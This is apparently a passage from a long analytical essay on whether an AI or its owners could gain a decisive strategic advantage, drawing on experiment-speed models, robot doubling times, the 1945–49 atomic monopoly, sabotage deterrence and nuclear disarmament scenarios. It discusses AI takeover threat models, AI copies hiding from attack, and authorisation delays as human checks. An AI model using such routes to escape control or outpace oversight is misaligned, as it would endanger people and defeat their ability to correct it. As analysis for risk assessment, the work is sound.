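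Let $\beta$ be the agent's intelligence, on a scale from 0 to 1. With probability $\beta$ the agent picks the best hypothesis in the pool, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction $r$ of the pool is useful, the chance that its next test succeeds is

$$\pi(\beta) = \beta + (1-\beta)r$$

The speed-up from intelligence is the ratio of two such chances:

$$M = \frac{\pi(\beta_{\text{high}})}{\pi(\beta_{\text{low}})}$$

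Luuk gives a superintelligent agent a $\beta$ of 0.9 and an ordinary one 0.1. If one hypothesis in ten is useful, the superintelligent agent succeeds in 91 percent of its tests (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and the ordinary agent in 19 percent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), so the superintelligent agent is about 4.8 times as fast. If every hypothesis is useful, it has no advantage. As useful hypotheses get rarer, random picks help the ordinary agent less, and the speed-up approaches its upper limit of 9 (0.9/0.1).

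The ceiling of 9 depends only on the two values of $\beta$. Against an agent with a $\beta$ of 0.009, the ceiling would be 100. Nobody has measured $\beta$ for human scientists, so we can't use the model to estimate how much faster than people an AI would be. The model is more informative about the top of the scale, where an agent that always chooses perfectly is at most 1.11 times as fast as one with a $\beta$ of 0.9, because both spend nearly all their time on tests they have to run anyway.

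Luuk also simulated the process 100 times in each of six cases. The agent could test some hypotheses only after confirming others, much as inventions build on earlier ones. A digital test took 1 unit of time and a physical test took 100. The table gives the average time each agent took to make every discovery open to it.

| Case | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Perfect agent | Speed-up, ordinary to superintelligent |
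|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already available, no useless hypotheses added | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge already available, many useless hypotheses | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with authorisation delays | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with authorisation delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

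The perfect agent needs 902 time units in the physical case and 9.4 in the digital one. This gap mostly follows from the assumption that physical tests take 100 times as long. In both cases the agent runs about nine tests, one after another, and more intelligence could not reduce that number.

The implications for a takeover depend on how long a real test takes. At a month per test, the superintelligent agent would finish in about ten months and the ordinary one in more than seven years. Luuk describes this as an explosion in slow motion, and this pace rules out a takeover within weeks through new physical inventions. But a lead of more than six years is longer than any Bostrom found in twentieth-century technology races. The model is therefore much better evidence against a very fast takeover than against a decisive lead.

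The authorisation delays represent rules such as requiring several people to approve a dangerous step. Ten important hypotheses took 20 times as long to test in the digital case and five times as long in the physical one. Luuk concludes that such delays slow a superintelligent agent disproportionately, because it wastes so little time otherwise. This is true in relative terms, but the digital delays added 56 units of time to the ordinary agent's work and only 41 to the superintelligent agent's, which still finished in about a third of the ordinary agent's time. If a digital test takes an hour, the delays stretch the superintelligent agent's work from about ten hours to two days. The delays would be useful only if they lasted long enough for people to notice what the agent was doing.

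Luuk accepts that some routes avoid slow experiments. An AI might need only software, which it can test in seconds, or it might get control of an existing weapon. In the table's first case, where most of the knowledge is available, even the ordinary agent finishes quickly. Luuk presents this as a dilemma for people who expect a fast takeover, since intelligence adds little when the problem is easy, and a hard physical problem takes many slow tests. But an AI doesn't need a large speed-up if the remaining work is short and nobody else is trying to do it.

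### Cheaper tests and fewer of them

Because the model fixes the test time, a cleverer agent cannot design better tests, which is one of the most useful things it could do. Luuk calls this the model's strongest assumption. The paper replies that a new method would itself need testing, which takes time, but concedes that later experiments could then go much faster.

Developing faster instruments first could save a great deal of time. Suppose a discovery needs nine tests of 100 days each, which would take 900 days. If the agent first spends 200 days developing an instrument that makes each test ten times as fast, it finishes in 290 days. With more tests, the overall speedup gets closer to tenfold.

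Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a real example, predicts a protein's shape by computer, often in minutes, where a laboratory might need months or years. But it learned to do this from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over the previous fifty years. This supports both the objection and Luuk's reply, because AlphaFold 2 made a quick test possible, but only after laboratories had done a great deal of slow work.

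A clever agent can also learn more from each test. Suppose one of 1,000 blood samples is contaminated. Testing them one at a time could take 999 tests. Testing a mixture of half the samples shows which half contains the contaminated one, and repeating this finds it in ten tests. In Luuk's model each test settles a single hypothesis, which excludes this kind of improvement. Luuk argues that richer tests would help only by a constant factor, but a constant factor of 100 would be an enormous advantage for an agent racing its rivals.

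Good theory can sometimes replace a test. In 1945 American physicists trusted their design for a uranium bomb so much that the United States dropped it on Hiroshima without a full-scale trial, though they did test the more complicated plutonium bomb before it was used. Luuk gives an example where theory wasn't enough. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, but nobody detected it until 2012. Theory was enough for the uranium bomb partly because its designers already had years of laboratory data on uranium.

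Running tests in parallel helps the less intelligent side too. When the superintelligent agent is 4.8 times as fast, a rival with five laboratories would find useful hypotheses at about the same rate. A state with a large research budget could therefore make up for some lack of intelligence. Luuk points out that parallel work can't shorten a single long test or a series in which each test depends on the last, and that an agent needs money and permission to run many laboratories.

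### How well AI chooses experiments

Researchers have begun to measure how much better AI is than people at choosing experiments, at least in AI research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set eight open-ended problems, such as choosing training data for a language model, and recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem. Each expert or model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI system did all the programming, which separated judgment about experiments from coding skill.

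Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100, a chip for running AI. Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much chip time each model and the best human expert needed to reach the same score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much.

The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, so AI is getting faster at reaching results that people can reach. But the models' final scores, regardless of chip time, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

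This is encouraging for premise 3 in one respect. Jaffe and Sherburn counted chip time rather than the number of experiments, so an AI could do well by designing shorter experiments, which Luuk's model leaves out. However, they deliberately chose problems with quick feedback. An AI can't learn in an afternoon whether a robot's elbow will last ten years, and good judgment about training data may not carry over to metal fatigue.

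### The backlog in the laboratory

Outside computing, testing already seems to be holding scientists back. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week and that they spent most of that time on more research. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble (2026) reports that nearly half of these scientists had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

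Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the delays move to later stages. Hall's magazine report on the same study, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that AI is helping less in the laboratory than elsewhere. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls checking the coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and research funders.

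If laboratory work takes 40 percent of a project's time, making everything else instantaneous would make the project only 2.5 times as fast. Yet Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) report in *Science at the Frontier* that 98 percent of the academic ChatGPT users who answered their survey expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. Over half of the average user's scientific messages concerned reading and writing, so this expectation may rest largely on experience with the stages where AI already helps.

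The backlog is weaker evidence for a permanent limit. Scientists were reporting their own impressions, and a longer list of ideas doesn't mean anyone is testing fewer of them. In Luuk's terms, an AI that suggests many more hypotheses without choosing better ones only makes the pool bigger. An AI with the judgment that Jaffe and Sherburn measured could shorten the list by throwing out bad ideas. Laboratories could also buy more equipment or automate it, so the limit again depends on how fast people and machines can build things.

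### Three stages of an industrial explosion

An industrial explosion is growth that accelerates as robots and factories build more robots and factories. The term comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), the group's self-described rough research note, expects this growth to start later than an explosion in AI capabilities and to be slower at first. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as training ends, but would need years to build millions of copies of a perfect robot.

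In the first stage, AI directs human workers. They might wear cameras and microphones and get constant advice, while AI reorganises whole factories around what it learns. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold:

| Source of the gain | Increase |
|---|---|
| Each worker produces more | About 2 times |
| Companies organise their work better | About 3 times |
| Former office workers move to manual jobs | About 2 times |
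| All three together | About 10 times |

The estimate for workers is based partly on studies in which the best workers in a firm produced 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker. The estimate for companies comes from a similar comparison, in which top firms were about three times as productive as the average.

Multiplying these numbers probably counts some of the gain twice, since top firms are productive partly because they have better workers and machines. Doubling the number of manual workers also doesn't double output unless the added workers have tools and materials. In the Berlin airlift, better methods and facilities together raised trips per plane by a factor of only 1.7. A tenfold gain across the whole economy would be extraordinary, but even a twofold or threefold gain would greatly strengthen any state that achieved it before its rivals.

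In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and make more robots. A network of factories, rather than any single robot, would do the copying by making the parts, the machines that make the parts, and so on, much as in Cotra's idea of self-sufficient AI. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things almost atom by atom.

### How long the first doubling might take

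The speed of the second stage depends on the doubling time, which is how long the number of robots takes to double. Forethought reports that the most recent doubling took six years, and estimates by two different methods that AI could cut this to about a year with today's physical technology.

One method compares the value of factories with what they produce. If a factory worth $1 billion adds $1 billion of value in a year, it can in principle pay for a copy of itself in a year. For American manufacturing in 2022, Forethought uses $5.4 billion of capital and $2.6 billion of value added. Both figures should be in trillions. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2026) puts the value added at $2.67 trillion, and the bureau's data in CEIC's *Net Stock of Private Fixed Assets* put the capital at $5.46 trillion. The mistake doesn't affect the result, because it is the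 same in both figures:

$$\text{doubling time} \approx \frac{\text{value of capital}}{\text{value added per year}} = \frac{5.46}{2.67} \approx 2\ \text{years}$$

The note's summary table prints this formula upside down, but the calculation in the text uses the correct form. Forethought then shortens the two years to one or less by assuming that superhuman AI would make factories two to four times as productive.

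If each new machine started work as soon as it was finished, growth would compound and the estimate would fall from two years to about 1.4, even without help from AI. But most factories can't make other factories. In 2022, machinery plants accounted for only 6 percent of American manufacturing capital, while the chemical industry, which includes medicines, accounted for 27 percent. The calculation also leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories, which would have to double as well.

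The other method estimates how soon a robot could earn back what it cost to build. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot, working day and night, could work three times as many hours and get twice as much done per hour. Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year, so a robot that cost $100,000 to make would pay for itself in five months.

Forethought lengthens this estimate to between one and two years, because companies would have to build new factories, and building them in weeks would cost much more. It then halves the estimate to about a year or less, on the grounds that AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of the cost of a robot.

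This method depends heavily on how good the robots are. If robots with clumsy hands got only half as much done per hour as a person, each would earn $60,000 a year and take 20 months to pay for itself, not counting new factories. If weekly breakdowns also cut their output by 29 percent, as in the earlier repair example, it would take 28 months. The value of a robot's work would also fall as robots became common, unless the supply of materials and machines grew with them.

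Forethought is more confident in the estimate based on factory capital, but it suggests a first doubling of about a year in the main text of the note and "a few years" at the end of the appendix. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years during periods of strong demand. One year is therefore possible, but at the optimistic end for an industry that still has to learn to make its product well.

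### Ten doublings

Starting from 100,000 robots, ten doublings would produce about 100 million, the lower of Lee's two figures for how many robots an AI would need to replace people. At a constant one year per doubling, this would take ten years.

The doublings might get faster as factories learn to make robots more cheaply. Across the economy as a whole, according to research that Forethought cites, costs halve after about three doublings of production. If robots cost half as much, the same factories can make twice as many. The first three doublings would then take a year each, the next three six months each, and the next three three months each. The tenth would take about six weeks. The total is

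$$3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.125 \approx 5.4\ \text{years}$$

| First doubling takes | Ten doublings at a constant rate | Ten doublings if the growth rate doubles every three |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 years | 2.7 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 5.4 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 10.8 years |
| 6 years, as most recently | 60 years | 32 years |

Lee's forecast of 10 to 20 years from a working prototype fits a first doubling that takes two years, whether or not later doublings are faster. Much of the disagreement about robots is therefore about whether the first doubling takes one year or two, and whether costs fall as they have in other industries. Forethought thinks the growth rate could double after one to five doublings.

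The accelerating version can't continue for long, because it would produce an infinite number of robots by the end of the sixth year. Even the tenth doubling would mean making 50 million robots in six weeks, more than four times as fast as the world makes cars. If every doubling took a year, the tenth would mean making robots about half as fast as the world makes cars, which seems much more achievable.

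### Robots, buildings and materials today

Companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by May 2025, according to Forethought. Factories install about half a million industrial robots a year, but most are arms fixed to the floor that repeat a few movements. These arms are useful for making robots, but they can't travel to a substation and repair it.

Factory construction can grow quickly. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment* (2026) records that American spending on factory buildings rose from $82 billion in 2021 to $235 billion in 2024, doubling about every two years, before falling slightly in 2025. Government subsidies, especially for chip factories, paid for part of this boom, and some of the increase was inflation. Manufacturing output has grown much more slowly so far, with value added rising by less than 9 percent between 2022 and 2025, even before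 adjusting for inflation. A new factory produces nothing until it has machines, workers and suppliers, so a construction boom may take years to raise output.

Raw materials in general should not be much of a limit at first. A hundred million 70 kg robots would weigh 7 million tonnes in total, less than half a percent of the world's annual steel output. Running them on 100 watts each, about what a human body uses, would take 10 gigawatts, the output of about ten large nuclear reactors.

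Forethought expects energy to set the eventual limit. Five percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion robots if they were as efficient as people. But that many robots would weigh more than all the steel the world could make in 3,500 years at today's rate, so materials would probably become a problem long before then.

Shortages of individual components are a more immediate concern. A robot needs motors, precise gears, magnets, batteries and chips, and production stops if any one of them runs out. Forethought accepts that if one kind of equipment gets cheaper much more slowly than the rest, it could hold everything else back. Similarly, extra ships could not help Rommel in North Africa while the road limited his supplies. A good planner could redesign the robot to avoid a scarce part, or place orders years ahead for the equipment that takes longest to make. But an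 AI that started preparing only after deciding to take over would still have to wait for a new mine or chip factory to be built.

### Nanotechnology

Much smaller machines might avoid these delays. Forethought argues that small things are quicker to build because they can take in materials faster relative to their weight. Some bacteria populations double in hours. Populations of fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. Forethought therefore treats days or weeks as a reasonable limit on how fast artificial machines could eventually double in number. At one doubling a week, a thousandfold increase would take ten weeks.

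These animals show that fast self-copying is possible, but they copy only themselves, using food made by other living things. Nobody has shown that something like a fruit fly could make a computer chip or a steel girder. Forethought suggests that tiny machines might first multiply and then follow instructions to build larger machines, but the second step has no precedent.

Scientists have argued for decades about whether machines could build things atom by atom. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that mechanical fingers would be too thick to handle single atoms and that the atoms would stick to them. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea, replied that living cells already assemble complicated molecules without such fingers. His example shows that some molecular machinery works, mostly in water and with a limited set of materials, but not that machines could build almost anything,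 as the most ambitious versions of the idea require. Genewein and colleagues say it is not certain that even a superintelligence could reshape matter arbitrarily with tiny robots.

Bostrom thought molecular nanotechnology would be useful to a superintelligence whatever its goals, and the fastest takeover scenarios often rely on it. Luuk's argument applies most strongly here, because the AI would be inventing something physical that nobody has made before. If a working design needed 50 tests in sequence and each took a week, the tests alone would take almost a year. Better simulations might cut the number to five, but the first 50 tests might instead reveal 500 more problems. An AI could also skip some of the hardest work by starting from living cells, which already copy themselves.

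Nanotechnology is therefore a poor basis for predicting a takeover within weeks, though we can't rule out that it would shorten the later stages of an industrial explosion. An AI that had to rely on larger robots would probably need at least several years, and it would spend most of that time building things that are hard to hide.

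## Whether rivals could respond in time

If an AI or its owners needed several years to build factories, other people would have time to notice and act. Premise 4 is that rivals could neither stop the leader nor catch up, but they might copy its technology, sabotage its data centres or threaten to retaliate. A lead is decisive only if the leader uses it to gain control before any of these works.

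### The American atomic monopoly, 1945–49

For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it had very few of them.

| | Bombs | Bombers able to carry them |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1945 | 2 | Fewer than 50 |
| Mid-1946 | 9 | About 30 |
| Mid-1947 | 13 | About 30 |
| Mid-1948 | 50 | About 30 |
| Mid-1949 | 170 | More than 100 |

Through mid-1948, American atomic bombs came in parts that took 39 men about two days to assemble. Each bomb was so heavy that the ground crew had to lower it into a pit, roll the bomber over it and hoist it in.

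In December 1948 an American war plan called Trojan assigned 133 atomic bombs to 70 Soviet cities, although the United States had owned only 50 that summer. The following May, a committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that such an attack, if all of it got through, would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. But the committee judged that the attack alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender and would do little to stop the Soviet army from advancing quickly into western Europe.

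Even that assumed the bombers would find their targets. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force, he ordered a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio. By his account, not one crew completed the mission as planned.

Some of these limits resulted from political choices. In August 1945, planners expected to make at least three bombs a month, which would have produced about 30 by the next summer instead of the actual nine. But many of the scientists went home, one of the reactors was shut down to reduce wear, and the armed forces shrank from 12 million people to about 1.5 million in two years. Better bomb designs, proven in tests in spring 1948, later raised the limit by using plutonium and uranium much more efficiently.

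Under Pimpale's narrower definition of decisive strategic advantage, the United States only had to stop the Soviet bomb programme, not conquer the country. That would have taken fewer bombs than conquest but much better information than American planners had, because they knew little about where the Soviet nuclear plants were. They also had less time than they expected. In July 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949.

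The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy of the American plutonium bomb because spies had passed on the design. That probably saved the Soviets a year or two, but they still had to find uranium and build reactors, which took most of the four years between the first American and Soviet tests.

### The debate on preventive war

The historian Marc Trachtenberg showed in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that many American officials and officers took preventive war seriously because they knew their advantage would not last. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested that Americans might have to start a war for the sake of peace. The air force suspended a general who had told a reporter he could destroy the Soviet atomic plants in a week. President Truman then called preventive war a weapon of dictators. According to Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive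 Strategic Advantage*, the idea never went beyond a strategy exercise.

NSC-68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, rejected a surprise attack on the Soviet Union partly because bombing would probably not make the Soviet government give in, and Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It also objected on moral grounds, which many Americans would have shared. Since the practical and moral reasons both weighed against an attack, nobody can tell whether moral objections alone would have stopped a president who expected to win.

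Pimpale quotes President Eisenhower's objection that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". But Eisenhower said this in 1957, when many of the bodies would have been American.

The United States was arguably closer to a decisive advantage after it lost its nuclear monopoly, because having enough weapons mattered more than being the only country with any. By 1953 it had more than 1,000 bombs, while the Soviet Union had perhaps a tenth as many and few ways to deliver them to America. A four-year lead in a revolutionary weapon was therefore not decisive for a democracy with a small stockpile. This is weaker evidence about what a ruthless leader could have done with factories running at full speed from 1945.

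### How quickly a new technology becomes military power

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argued in *Engines of Power* (2023) that AI will probably affect armies much as electricity did. Electricity is a *general-purpose technology*, meaning one that keeps improving and has uses throughout the economy. Such technologies strengthen armed forces slowly, because industry first has to learn to use them and train enough people. Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, but American factories did not get half of their mechanical power from electric motors until about 1920. On this view, the country that adopts the technology most widely gains the most, even if another country invented it.

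However, AI could speed up its own adoption. Factory owners had to replace steam engines and often rearrange whole buildings to benefit from electric motors. Where people already work on computers, AI needs much less new equipment, and it can write the software that connects it to existing systems, train the staff or do the job itself. The American military was using Claude in a major war little more than a year after adding it to Maven.

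However, Maven directed missiles and aircraft that the United States already had. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. The history of electricity is therefore a poor guide to how fast AI could improve planning or cyberattacks, but a better one to how fast it could put a million new drones into service.

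### Why a small lead may not be enough

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether winning the race to build highly capable AI would bring domination. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability, and suggest that defeating a rival may take a large gap, such as level 30 against level 15. People who favour racing seem to assume that, at some level, a lead of one level will be enough.

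A lead that large would be hard to keep. A follower can train its own model on the leader's answers (*distillation*), which takes fewer resources than repeating the leader's discoveries. It can also steal the leader's model. On a five-level scale of computer security, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level 2 or 3, while only level 5 would reliably keep out the best-equipped state spies. They accept that none of this is conclusive, since AI might also help companies defend themselves.

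The leads that outsiders can measure are short. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the best proprietary models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each open-weight model, he looked for the date when a publicly available proprietary model first scored as well on the same index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

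The lag depends partly on when it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when its developer released it on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day each day. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months since January. Both measurements exclude unreleased models, so the leaders' real advantage may be larger. But three or four months is near the bottom of the range of 1 to 60 months that Bostrom found in twentieth-century technology races.

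### Why the same few months could matter more

A three-month lead represents more progress when AI development is faster. METR's estimate suggests that progress at Anthropic has already roughly doubled in speed. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a larger, tenfold speedup in a future where AI does all AI research.

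| Speed of progress compared with before | What a three-month lead is worth at the old speed |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 3.3 months |
| 1.4 times | 4.2 months |
| 2 times | 6 months |
| 2.9 times | 8.7 months |
| 10 times | 2.5 years |

This assumes that the follower stays three months behind. If better AI speeds up research more, the leader's lead will also grow beyond three months. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much help Anthropic's researchers must be getting from AI. Because capabilities depend on both algorithms and the computing power used for training, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress on their own.

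Better algorithms require both researchers' work and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of progress rises with the square root of the researchers' work, so AI would have to multiply that work by four to nine to double or triple the rate of progress. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because good ideas get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

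Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent. Tadepalli argues that the company would also have bought many more chips for experiments, and that AI's share falls below half once the calculation includes them. He uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

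$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{chips}^{0.45}$$

Labour here includes work by AI. The formula also shows what a rival could gain by stealing a model. Suppose the theft gives it as much research labour as the leader, but it has only a quarter of the chips for experiments. Its software would then improve at $0.25^{0.45}$, or about 54 percent, of the leader's speed, and it would immediately start falling behind again. A rival with the same labour and four times the chips would progress 87 percent faster than the leader. Similarly, the bomb design the Soviets stole was of little use to them until they had plutonium.

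A few months' lead in AI research could become a wide gap in capability, especially over rivals without many chips. The gap in machinery would grow more slowly. If the number of robots doubled every year, a country that started the same build-up three months late would still have 84 percent as many robots as the leader.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals could also slow the leader down. Hendrycks and colleagues think they would, because a country with a much more powerful AI would threaten everyone else's survival whether or not it kept control of the AI. They call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Each country holds back from trying to dominate the others because it expects them to disable its AI project.

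They describe sabotage as a series of increasingly drastic steps:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and find out what they are building.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil the training or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centres' cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles hit the data centres or their power stations.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

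Protecting a data centre from a rival's attack by building it underground would be difficult. One analysis estimates that construction would take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data centre, and that the whole project would cost several hundred billion dollars. To keep an attack on computers from starting a war, the same analysis proposes that countries agree in advance on the steps of escalation, build large data centres far from cities and allow inspections.

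Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that this standoff already exists. It works only if every major power believes that its rivals take superintelligence seriously, would attack to prevent it, and would either succeed or start a total war. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it, and a bomb is much easier to recognise than the approach of superintelligence.

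METR's experience supports this doubt. Even with extensive access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could say only that the company's July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). A foreign government would usually know much less.

Mowshowitz also asks what a few months of sabotage would achieve, since companies keep backups. Hendrycks and colleagues compare their proposal to Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, which Iran soon replaced. But a short delay helps a rival more if it is close behind. If the leader is three months ahead, a two-month delay removes two-thirds of its lead. Sabotage could stop one country from dominating even if it delayed superintelligence only briefly.

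Open attacks on data centres are less plausible. The two leading countries in AI, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either risking war over activity that looks harmless. The United States did, however, risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. An attack would be more likely if AI were visibly improving itself very fast, but by then the attacker might have only weeks to decide.

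Sabotage would also work better against a country's project than against an AI acting for itself, because a missile can destroy a known data centre but not copies of itself the AI has already hidden elsewhere.

### Could AI disarm a nuclear rival?

A country that had fallen behind in AI could still threaten nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of dominance. A country with *subnuclear dominance* could, for example, shut down a rival's power grid by cyberattack, but the rival would keep its nuclear deterrent. A country with a *strategic monopoly* could also disarm the rival.

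To do that, it would have to find and destroy the rival's weapons, stop its leaders from ordering a launch, or intercept whatever they launched. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might locate submarines and mobile launchers, build a working missile defence, or confuse the enemy with elaborate deceptions. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome these countermeasures. A country could add decoys or move its launchers more often.

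Much depends on how much equipment each method needs.

| Task | How AI could help | What the attacker needs in quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Find submarines | Pick out faint signals from noise | Sensors across large areas of ocean |
| Find mobile launchers | Combine images and predict movements | Satellites or drones that watch almost continuously |
| Destroy the weapons | Choose targets and time the strikes | Accurate missiles, and submarines or aircraft that can sink submarines |
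| Intercept surviving missiles | Tell warheads from decoys | Interceptors and radars |
| Disable command systems | Find flaws in the software | Very little, but it needs a way into isolated systems |

Better sensors can reduce the number of missiles an attacker needs. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and a launcher can drive at 40 km/h in any direction. When the missile arrives, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 km of where it started, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If each warhead destroys vehicles within 5 km, it covers about 79 square kilometres, so the attacker needs at least 16 warheads for one launcher. If satellites track the launcher throughout and can redirect the missile in flight, one warhead might be enough, but the satellites have to be in orbit beforehand.

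Interceptors are harder to do without. If a country has $W$ warheads, a first strike destroys a fraction $s$ of them, and the attacker fires $n$ interceptors at each survivor, each with a chance $k$ of hitting, then the average number that get through is

$$W(1-s)(1-k)^n$$

Suppose the country has 1,500 warheads, somewhat fewer than Russia deploys, and the strike destroys 95 percent of them, leaving 75. With two interceptors for each remaining warhead, and an 80 percent chance that each interceptor hits, three warheads get through on average. With four for each, or 300 in all, there is still about an 11 percent chance that at least one warhead gets through. These figures also assume that each interceptor fails independently, but one good decoy might fool all four. In 2025 the United States had 44 interceptors designed to stop intercontinental missiles.

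A better planner could improve $s$ and $k$, but it would still need the interceptors, and expanding the factories that make them takes years. Cyberattacks on command systems are the most plausible way around these limits, because they need the least equipment. But the attacker couldn't rehearse on the real systems, and one missed submarine can carry dozens of warheads. Rendall and colleagues also cite the view that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power are like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This comparison is a reason not to rule out such an attack, but it doesn't suggest that one will be possible soon.

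Pimpale notes that the threat of retaliation fails against an attacker who doesn't care about the deaths it would cause. An AI acting for itself might not care about those deaths, but it would still lose data centres, power stations and the people who maintain them. A self-sufficient AI with its industry spread widely would be less vulnerable.

Rivals can react before they are sure an attack is coming. Rendall and colleagues warn that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make countries quicker to launch in a crisis. A country that ordered thousands of interceptors would alarm its rivals years before the system worked, and they could respond by building more warheads or attacking while they still could.
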